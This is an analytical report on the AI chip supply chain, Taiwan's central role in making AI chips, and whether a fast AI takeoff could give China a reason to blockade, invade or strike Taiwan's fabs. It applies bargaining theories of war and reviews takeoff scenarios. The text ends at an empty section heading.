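# Great-Power Conflict over AI Chips: Taiwan and China's Possible Response to a Fast Takeoff

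## How AI chips are made, why Taiwan matters and what a fast takeoff is

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Companies install them by the hundred thousand in data centres. This processing power, called compute, largely determines how capable an AI system can become and how many people can use it. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, an island of about 23 million people off the Chinese coast. The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as its territory. The United States sells Taiwan weapons, and American companies buy most of the chips.

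Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research, after which progress could become very rapid. If one country seemed close to that point, its rival might want to stop it, and Taiwan's chip factories would be one place to strike. Analysts disagree about whether this makes a war more likely. Much of their disagreement depends on where each step of chipmaking happens, what China and the United States have committed to over Taiwan, and whether rapid progress would need new chips.

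### From design to server

Making an AI chip starts with designing it, and American companies dominate this stage. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia, an American company, had sold about half of them, and its chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google came second, mainly with chips for its own data centres. Amazon and AMD, also American, had smaller shares. The fifth designer, Huawei, is Chinese and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

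Most of these companies own no chip factories, or fabs. A fab builds chips in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern or deposit new material, and the cycle begins again. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only one company in the world, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that can print with it. Each weighs about 165 tons. American and allied export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, therefore has to work with an older type of ultraviolet light, which raises its costs and lowers its yield, the number of usable chips per wafer, as Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, explains. (Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and wrote the book partly to present Taiwan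 as an indispensable partner, but most of its figures come from market researchers.)

Taiwan has a strong position in the chip supply chain, but it cannot make chips alone. Fabs also depend on raw materials from other countries. Chinese companies provide almost all the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Qatar produces 34% of the world's helium, which fabs use to keep the air around the wafers inert. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes how the war in Iran forced Qatar to halt production this year.

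Taiwan dominates fabrication. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their AI chip designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs and sells none of its own. Chipmakers label each generation of their process, or node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. These numbers are trade names and no longer measure any part of the chip. The leading AI chips of 2025 came from nodes in the 3 to 5 nanometre range. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of fabrication at such advanced nodes. Fabrication produces a logic die, the small rectangle of silicon that does the calculating.

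An AI chip needs very fast memory beside its logic die. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips, which give data a short distance to travel and many paths to take. South Korea leads in making it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33%, and the American company Micron 18%. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The Chinese firm CXMT has reached 10% of the market for ordinary memory chips but is not listed among the makers of high-bandwidth memory.

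The memory then travels to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins it to the logic die. In the most common method, TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. Packaging has recently become one of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain. Figures published by the market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's 2026 capacity at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, with another 50,000 to 60,000 at outside packaging firms. That would give TSMC about 70% of the total, and some of the outside firms are Taiwanese too. TSMC has begun to make AI wafers at a plant in Arizona, but David Feith, a former White House technology official, said in Taipei that as of June 2026 those wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

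The last step is to mount the finished chips on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. Taiwanese companies, including Foxconn, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec, lead here as well. Sherry Hsiao notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) that Nvidia's Vera Rubin server platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. Some of the Taiwanese server makers, however, assemble servers near the border between the United States and Mexico, and Tung expects them to move that work to Texas. An attack on Taiwan would not stop those plants directly, but they would soon run out of chips.

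Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes an AI chip's logic die about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. So at any moment, about four months of future AI chips are partly finished, most of them in Taiwan or on their way there.

### All chips, leading-edge chips and AI chips

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chip production range from 20% to more than 90%. Most are correct but measure different things.

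Taiwan accounts for roughly one fifth of the world's semiconductor output, according to *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026). That total includes memory, sensors, power chips and the cheap controllers in cars and washing machines, most of which come from elsewhere. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*, writes that TSMC alone "produces more than half of all the world's chips". The two claims are hard to reconcile, since most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan. Kumar's figure probably refers to contract chipmaking, a narrower market that excludes companies making chips to their own designs. Counterpoint Research gives TSMC 75% of revenue in that market in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, forecasts 44% for TSMC this year, because IDC's definition of the industry also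 includes packaging firms and companies such as Intel that make their own processors.

The usual estimate of Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production is about 90%. The Stimson Center uses this figure for the most advanced logic chips physically made in Taiwan, and *Beyond the Silicon Shield* gives 90 to 92% of capacity below 10 nanometres. News reports, including one from Semafor, often say instead that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips. TSMC's share will diverge from Taiwan's as the company builds plants abroad.

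Tung's book cites much lower figures from TrendForce, which estimates that Taiwan had 68% of the world's advanced capacity in 2021 and will have 56% in 2030, while the American share grows from 18% to 24%. The 68% and 90% figures measure different things, probably because TrendForce counts older nodes as advanced. Its American total for 2030 includes GlobalFoundries, which gave up developing nodes below 12 nanometres in 2018, so its definition must extend at least to 12 nanometres. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute counted only nodes of 6 nanometres and below. It expects Taiwan to hold 61% of world capacity at those nodes in 2029, the United States 16%, South Korea 11%, Japan 7% and China 1%. This forecast assumes that every company will carry out its announced building plans. Intel and Samsung have both fallen behind such plans before, so Taiwan's real share in 2029 may well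 be higher.

AI chips are a third category, and the most important one for this report. Nearly all of them pass through TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, and the main exception is Huawei's 6%. Yet they are only a small part of what leading-edge fabs produce. Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 the four big American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI therefore took around 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers, and most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and ordinary servers.

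The 12% figure means that memory and packaging, rather than the fabs, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. It also means that a fab outside Taiwan with only a few percent of the world's leading-edge output could replace a sizeable part of the supply if it made only AI dies and someone outside Taiwan could package them. A forecast of Taiwan's share of leading-edge wafers is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips the world would lose without Taiwan.

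### Taiwan's status

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945 and then handed it to the Republic of China, then the government of all China. In 1949 the Communist Party won the Chinese civil war and founded the People's Republic in Beijing. The defeated government withdrew to Taiwan, where it still uses the name Republic of China. The People's Republic has never governed the island. Taiwan has its own elected president, army, currency and courts. But it lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing in 1971, and only about a dozen states now recognise it.

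Beijing regards Taiwan as a province that must return. It says it prefers peaceful unification, but a 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out. The claim is decades older than TSMC, which was founded in 1987. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has linked unification to what he calls the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese state media reported that Xi had called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

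American policy on defending Taiwan is deliberately vague, an approach known as strategic ambiguity. In 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing and closed its embassy in Taipei. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, a word American diplomats chose because it stops short of agreement, and it opposes any attempt by either side to change the situation by force. Also in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons and to maintain its own capacity to resist an attack on the island, but does not promise that it will fight. The ambiguity is meant to deter China from attacking and Taiwan from declaring independence, since neither can be sure whether American forces would defend the island. President Joe Biden said several times that they would, and each time officials explained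 that the policy had not changed.

Nobody outside the White House can therefore say with confidence what the United States would do, and a president might decide differently if the supply of AI chips were at stake. Hsiao argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance much more for the United States than for China, which already wanted the island.

### Fast takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. The usual explanation of how this could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. A slow takeoff would spread the same change over decades and leave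 governments time to adapt.

States care about the speed of a takeoff because the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take seriously the possibility that an "intelligence explosion" would give one state such a lead, for instance through weapons that others could not match. They also report reasons to doubt this, because new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production before they change an army, and spies might steal the breakthrough before its owner had made much use of it. Even so, a government that thought a rival was merely likely to gain a decisive advantage might feel pressure to act.

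Rendall and colleagues distinguish three places where the feedback could occur: AI could improve AI algorithms and software, design better chips, or help manufacture chips in larger numbers. The first can happen on existing computers, but the other two depend on fabs, memory plants and packaging lines, which take months or years to run and build.

Whether software alone could produce a fast takeoff depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose better software lets the same chips do twice as much research. The next doubling then takes less time than the last if it needs less than twice as much work, and more time if it needs more than twice as much. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one needs 1.5 times the work of the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. An unlimited number of them would fit into 48 months,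 though in reality some physical limit would intervene long before that. If each doubling instead needs three times the work, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps slowing. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the true ratio well enough to settle the question.

The main objection to a takeoff through software alone is that AI research consists largely of experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time make up 54 to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown, which lends the objection some support. The reply is that cleverer researchers would get more out of each experiment.

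If a takeoff needs a growing supply of chips, stopping Taiwan's factories would slow it quickly. The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and at that rate about half of all capacity is less than nine months old. If software alone is enough, the takeoff could continue in the leader's existing data centres, which an attack on Taiwan would leave running. Their chips would stay useful for some time, since the median leading AI chip has remained in use for training frontier models, the most capable of their day, for 3.9 years after its release. To stop a software takeoff, an attacker would have to reach the data centres themselves or strike Taiwan years in advance.

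### How close the world is, and who is ahead

AI already does a good part of AI research. By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading American laboratories, and Rendall and colleagues suggest this is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. For the loop to close, AI would also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

The United States leads China in AI models by months. Hsiao says this without giving a number and adds that the true gap is hard to assess. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Both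 comparisons cover only released models. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the lead inside the laboratories could be longer than either figure.

A lead of three to seven months would hardly matter in a slow takeoff, because the follower would reach each stage long before the leader could exploit it. In a fast takeoff, AI could advance much of the way from human level to superintelligence in that time.

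## The argument that an AI race gives China a reason to attack Taiwan

China wanted Taiwan long before anyone there made AI chips, but some analysts argue that the AI race has added a new motive to attack. An attack that stopped the island's chip factories would cut off the main source of American computing power, and Beijing might care about that a great deal if it expected the United States to pull permanently ahead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. They think American export controls are weakening the shield, since China has less to lose from a halt in production if it cannot buy the best chips anyway.

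### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that America's lead in AI depends on Taiwanese chips that China mostly cannot get. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick identify compute as China's weak point among the inputs to AI, since China has data from more than 1.1 billion internet users and nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. The head of Huawei's cloud business acknowledged the shortage in 2024, saying that "nobody will deny that we are facing limited computing power in China", and the AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it was short of chips.

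*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect a fast takeoff, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips suitable for AI development and China had about 15%. It expected this five-to-one ratio to hold through 2027. The US government has since moved to let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips, the H200, so the ratio may have changed.

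A lead of a few months is hardly worth a war unless it could become permanent. Many American officials talk as if it could. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, said that neither country "can take the risk that the other one will develop a decisive advantage". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi and those around him believe AGI is imminent. They suggest that rapid progress in American laboratories, together with continued export controls and such talk from American officials, could make Chinese leaders reconsider. So the argument could hold even if Chinese leaders are sceptical now, as long as they might change their minds while there is still time to act. Defense One (2025), reporting on a hearing about AI, similarly suggests that Beijing's growing harassment of Taiwan looks more menacing if Beijing expects AGI within four years.

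If Chinese leaders came to expect a decisive American lead, they might try to slow American AI, as Washington has tried to slow China's. China has already restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see this as a sign that China is increasingly willing to escalate, but they also think its economic leverage may diminish. Stopping Taiwan's fabs would do far more damage, because American companies would lose most of their supply of new chips, though they would keep the ones they had.

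TSMC is building factories in Arizona, and as more production moves there, China gains less by stopping the factories in Taiwan. If China wanted to stop them, it would therefore have reason to act soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and they add that several important political dates fall before then. Xi has ordered the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. A Communist Party congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. An order to be ready is not a decision to invade, though, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick claim only that these events could make the period volatile.

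The argument also works best if Chinese leaders expect a takeoff within the next few years, a point that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not discuss. The AI Futures Project thinks that by the 2030s China would be in a strong position for a takeoff, with its own advanced chips and plenty of electricity. If Chinese leaders agree and expect a takeoff that late, they have no reason to attack, because their position improves as they wait, and they would do better to build fabs.

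Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say politics will remain Beijing's main motive, since the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventually settling Taiwan's status. They describe AI as an additional incentive, because an attack could serve both unification and "leveling the AI playing field". They also give reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy, doubts about the PLA after its corruption scandals, and the possibility that Beijing regards AGI as hype. Still, the additional incentive might bring forward an invasion that China had planned for later, or tip a decision that was already close. Rendall and colleagues argue, more modestly and more defensibly, that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. That could happen even if nobody in Beijing planned an attack for the sake of chips.

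### Destroying the fabs without capturing them

If China's aim is to keep chips from the United States, destroying TSMC's factories would be enough. People often object that China would have nothing to gain because it could not capture the factories in working order, but this assumes that China wants to use them.

The semiconductor analyst Claus Aasholm raised this possibility before most of the current debate about AGI. Aasholm (2024), in *What if China doesn't want TSMC's factories*, asks whether mined factories and remote switches that disable the lithography machines would deter Beijing, since a plan for unification might include destroying Taiwan's chip industry. Aasholm was thinking about market share rather than AI, disclaims any expertise in geopolitics, and has no sign that such an attack is coming. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the argument, *Semiconductor analyst theorizes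 that China might want to destroy TSMC*, Taiwan has 22% of the world's chipmaking capacity, South Korea 28% and China 12%, so China's share would rise to about a third without the other two.

The arithmetic is less favourable than that. China would have 12 parts out of the remaining 50, or 24%, and only if South Korea's factories were lost as well as Taiwan's. If only Taiwan's were lost, China's share would rise to about 15%. These figures make market share a poor reason to start a war, but Aasholm is still right on the more general point that a threat to blow up the factories deters only an attacker who wants them intact.

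Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applies the same idea to AI. For a few years after 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some Americans would like a similar monopoly on advanced AI. In *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, Thompson points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. He argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board". A year earlier, in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he argued that bans on selling chips to China make it less dependent on Taiwan while America's AI industry grows more dependent on it. His remedy is to let Chinese companies buy from both Nvidia and TSMC, so that China would suffer too if the factories stopped.

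China's reason to strike would be strongest earlier than Thompson suggests, when China expected an American breakthrough but could still delay it. Once the United States had such an AI, bombing the fabs would be too late, because the chips running it would be in data centres far from Taiwan. However, China would be less certain at the earlier stage that the breakthrough was coming.

Destroying Taiwan's chip factories with missiles would be easier than a blockade or invasion, but it would serve only one of the two purposes that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. It would delay American AI without bringing Taiwan under Beijing's control. It would also kill people whom Beijing regards as its own citizens and risk war with the United States. A blockade or invasion that also stopped the factories could achieve both aims, but it would take a much greater military effort.

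*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a state project to build superintelligence could provoke an attack on the data centres and chip factories behind it. The attacker might expect the war to stay small because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman are discussing American infrastructure, but Taiwan's chip factories could be a more tempting target, because striking them would let China damage an American project without hitting American soil.

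### Taiwan in takeoff scenarios

*AI 2027*, a detailed story that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to imagine how China would respond to a fast takeoff. In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain automates its own research and stays ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By 2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government merges the country's AI companies into one project, and some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to neutralise the West's advantage in chips.

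In the scenario AI 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, AI is speeding up American research 25-fold and Chinese research only 10-fold. Chinese doves propose another theft, while hawks want action against Taiwan because TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips. China tries to open arms control talks, but American diplomats show no interest. By September, when OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms every human AI researcher, China still has not attacked Taiwan.

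In *AI 2027*, people who take a fast takeoff very seriously give China a severe shortage of compute and still expect it to try espionage, centralisation and diplomacy before war. A story cannot show what Chinese leaders really think, however. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if the United States were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, Beijing might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing "something dramatic", such as striking American data centres. The best outcome Alexander can see is that the danger pushes both sides into a deal.

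In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China brings forward an invasion it had always planned and takes most of Taiwan in late 2026 while the United States stays out. TSMC's engineers then destroy their own factory, which ruins China's plan to dominate compute in the short term. Late 2026 has now come without an invasion. In *A 2032 takeoff story*, the race is slower, and China responds to its chip shortage by tripling subsidies to its domestic chip industry, from about $40 billion a year to $120 billion. This fits the point about timing, since China can try to close the gap by spending more if a takeoff is years away.

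### Why a deal might fail

War over Taiwan would be ruinous for everyone involved, so the United States and China would both be better off with an agreement that avoided it. For example, the United States could promise to share the benefits of its AI and leave China alone. Political scientists have a standard explanation of why such promises may not work.

In 1995 James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from a puzzle. War destroys things of value, so some division of whatever two states are fighting over would leave both better off than fighting. Rational leaders should find it. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might not. Each side may have secrets about its own strength and resolve, together with a motive to bluff. Or the two may face a commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to refrain from using its strength later, and nobody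 stands above states to enforce the promise. The other state may then attack now because it expects to be weaker later, which makes the war preventive. (A pre-emptive attack, in Fearon's usage, comes from the advantage of striking first.)

A state can have a motive for preventive war without expecting to be invaded. In Fearon's account, it fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger. China could have this motive if it expected that superintelligent AI would let America dictate terms on Taiwan, trade or even China's form of government, whether or not it expected an American attack. The problem would remain even if Beijing completely trusted the American president, because one president cannot bind the next.

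An AI takeoff would be an extreme case of the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, points out that other countries can usually punish a state that breaks its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, have nothing to fear from other countries. The essay puts the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at more than 50%. Secrecy would make the problem worse, since satellites can find data centres but cannot show which algorithms run in them.

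The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same condition explains several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together gain from avoiding war. In a slow shift, the rising state can make repeated concessions while its rival is still strong enough to demand them. A fast takeoff would leave much less time for these concessions.

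Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and feared what Russia would do in the Balkans once it was stronger. Russia could not credibly promise restraint, because nothing would hold it to the promise later. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself. Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear mainly made Berlin more willing to risk a war. Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own. Researchers at the policy institute RAND have since studied the risk of preventive attack in an AI race. The 1914 precedent supports the view that AI could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. It gives weaker support to the view that China would plan a war over chips.

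### A worked example

A simple version of the model shows what the argument requires. Suppose everything in dispute between China and the United States, including Taiwan, is worth 1 in total. China's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today and would be 0.1 after an American takeoff. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it won. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

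If China fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits and the takeoff happens, America could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it would concede at most 0.2 to avoid one. Because 0.4 is more than 0.2, China fights now. America would rather promise China 0.5 than fight today, since it also expects only 0.4 from war, but it would have no reason to keep that promise after the takeoff.

The general rule is that China fights if the fall in its chances is greater than both sides' costs added together. Here the fall is 0.4 and the costs add up to 0.2. Higher costs change the result:

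| Cost of war to each side | China's value from war now | Most America would concede after a takeoff | China's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Fight |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Either |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Wait |

The harm a later war would do to America matters here, as well as the harm to China. The more the war would hurt America, the more America would concede to avoid it, even from a position of great strength.

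China would also be unsure whether a takeoff was coming. Suppose again that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If no takeoff happens, China's chance of winning stays at 0.5 and America would concede up to 0.6 to avoid war, so attacking would leave China 0.2 worse off than waiting. If a takeoff would have happened, attacking would leave China 0.2 better off. Since the possible gain and loss are equal, China should attack only if it thinks a takeoff is more than 50% likely.

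That threshold assumes that America would offer China the most generous deal it could accept. If China expected to get only the midpoint of the deals that both sides would accept (0.5 without a takeoff and 0.1 with one), the threshold would fall to 25%. A preventive attack would therefore be more attractive to China if America bargained harder.

The example makes war look more likely by leaving out two ways to avoid it. The first is for America to make concessions before the takeoff, while China is still strong. In Fearon's and Powell's full models, the rising state can offer its rival everything in dispute until power shifts. With the numbers above, that offer would prevent war if the years before the takeoff accounted for more than about 22% of the stake's total value. If the takeoff were a year away, they would probably account for much less. America also cannot simply give away Taiwan,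 which it does not govern. The second way is for America to limit its own advantage. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to transfer some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, and Thompson's proposal to sell chips to China would do something like this.

The example also assumes that an attack is certain to prevent the takeoff. If the attack might fail, leaving China to fight with a 0.1 chance of winning, China gains from attacking only if a takeoff was coming and the attack stops it. The chance of both has to exceed 50% to justify attacking. A government that thought a takeoff 70% likely, and gave its attack a 70% chance of preventing it, would wait, because the combined chance is only 49%. This threshold is especially hard to meet by attacking chip factories, since a takeoff driven by software could continue in American data centres.

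### What has to be true

The logic is valid, but the argument's strength depends on how likely its assumptions are. Chinese leaders would have to expect a takeoff soon and believe that it would give America a decisive advantage. Evidence that they regard AGI as distant, or as hype, would greatly weaken the argument, although they could change their minds.

For the argument to hold, the United States would also have to lose more compute and money than China if Taiwan's factories stopped, and the loss would have to come early enough to delay a takeoff. The PLA would have to be able to stop the factories by blockade, invasion or missiles, with losses that Beijing would accept. The pace of factory construction in Arizona and the future of export controls affect how long these conditions would hold and how much China would have to lose.

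Finally, war would have to be better than China's other options. In the worked example, China can only fight or wait. A real government could also steal models, sabotage data centres, buy or smuggle chips, or negotiate. Even a modest chance that one of these would work makes a war over Taiwan harder to justify.

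## The argument that chips would not lead China to war

Other analysts doubt that Taiwan's chip factories would have much effect on whether China goes to war. They think Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if the island made no chips, and that fear of losing the chips would not deter it. China's past behaviour is good evidence for this view, but the view explains why China would not invade to capture the factories much better than it explains why China would not attack to stop their production.

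### An aim older than AI

Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, argues that Beijing's interest in unification is "independent of and notwithstanding any rational economic benefit" from the island. Xi has tied his legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist Party rule in his lifetime. According to Hsiao, AI has changed the stakes mainly for Washington, because more and more American AI hardware depends on Taiwanese companies. Recent examples include AMD's Helios system and OpenAI's first self-designed chip, Jalapeño, which TSMC makes.

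The history of the dispute supports Hsiao's argument. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, before Taiwan had a chip industry. It fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996, after Taiwan's president visited the United States and while the island was preparing for its first direct presidential election. In August 2022 it held large military exercises around Taiwan because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, had visited Taipei.

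Two months later the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which harmed Chinese AI far more than Pelosi's visit could have. Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization and later limited exports of gallium and germanium. Its military pressure on Taiwan has therefore followed political events more closely than chip restrictions. But few governments took a fast takeoff seriously in 2022, so this record is a weak guide to what Beijing would do if it expected one.

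### The proposed ban on using foreign fabs

Hsiao also notes that, more recently, Chinese regulators had been considering whether to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made in foreign fabs, including TSMC's. Hsiao reasons that if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip factories, China would not be trying to end its AI industry's reliance on them.

The Financial Times made the proposal public in July 2026. According to The Standard's summary, *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*, the Ministry of Commerce was asking leading companies how to keep advanced Chinese technology and promising start-ups out of Western hands, and one idea was to ban foreign production of Chinese chip designs. The ministry seems to have worried mostly about losing designs. Shilov (2026), in *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*,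 stressed that the restrictions were only potential.

By October the ministry had dropped most of the idea. On 16 October it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft restricts technology for designing AI chips that combine several dies side by side or in stacks, which means exporters would need a licence. But companies that send technology abroad to have chips made would get the licence automatically, more or less on filing, according to 谢 and 黄's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The official notice, in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies only have to register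 such exports. The draft would therefore let Chinese companies keep using TSMC.

American rules that took effect on 19 November then led TSMC to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Before that, TSMC could check a Chinese design itself and accept it if the chip's computing power fell below the American limits. One source said that some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process this way. They can now generally order only 28- and 40-nanometre chips, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, and these chips are far too old for leading AI work.

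This weakens Hsiao's evidence, since Beijing chose to keep the route to TSMC open and Washington closed it. There is better evidence that China wants to rely on itself. Business Standard (2025) carried a Reuters report that a Chinese directive against foreign AI chips in data centres had already halted some projects, including one that planned to use Nvidia chips. The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent would put domestic chips first in their 2027 budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips. The shift to domestic chips was at least partly forced, because American restrictions were tightening.

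Even deliberate self-reliance has more than one possible explanation. It suggests that China does not plan to capture TSMC's factories and run them, but a government that expected a war to destroy those factories would also want its own supply first.

### A hollow prize

McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, argues that Taiwan's chip factories would be "a hollow prize" if China captured them. McCallion wrote the paper for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. The paper quotes a 2021 warning by Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind. It also quotes a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

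McCallion's argument holds even if the factories survive the fighting and their engineers stay, both of which are unlikely. Advanced fabs need ASML's lithography machines and equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. An industry study that McCallion cites found at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, and the vast majority are in the United States or allied countries. Those countries would stop sending machines, parts and materials. China could not replace these supplies, so production would stop, and rivals elsewhere would soon move on to newer processes. McCallion concludes that the hope of capturing TSMC is unlikely to affect whether China invades, or when.

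This part of the paper has aged well, since China still cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines.

McCallion also doubts that the factories protect Taiwan. If the economic cost of losing Taiwan's chips can deter Beijing, it will probably wait until it can make its own and then reconsider. But losing the chips will not stop Beijing if it is willing to accept the much greater losses of fighting the United States. McCallion cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war would cut China's GDP by 25 to 35% and America's by 5 to 10%. China's GDP was about $18 trillion in 2022, so even a 25% cut would be about $4.5 trillion. By comparison, an industry study estimated that electronics companies worldwide would lose $490 billion in revenue if Taiwan's contract chipmakers stopped for a year. Revenue and GDP are different measures, and the AI boom has since made a stoppage much more expensive, but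 the war would still cost China far more than losing the chips.

The argument is weak here because McCallion treats deterrence as all or nothing. Beijing would presumably weigh its likely losses from a war, and losing chips could matter if the decision was close.

The paper also dates from 5 October 2022, two days before the United States announced its first broad controls on AI chips and several weeks before ChatGPT was released. It mentions AI as one of several emerging military fields. McCallion was responding to people who feared that China would take the chip industry for itself, and had no reason to consider whether China might fear an American takeoff.

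### Whether America should fight for chips

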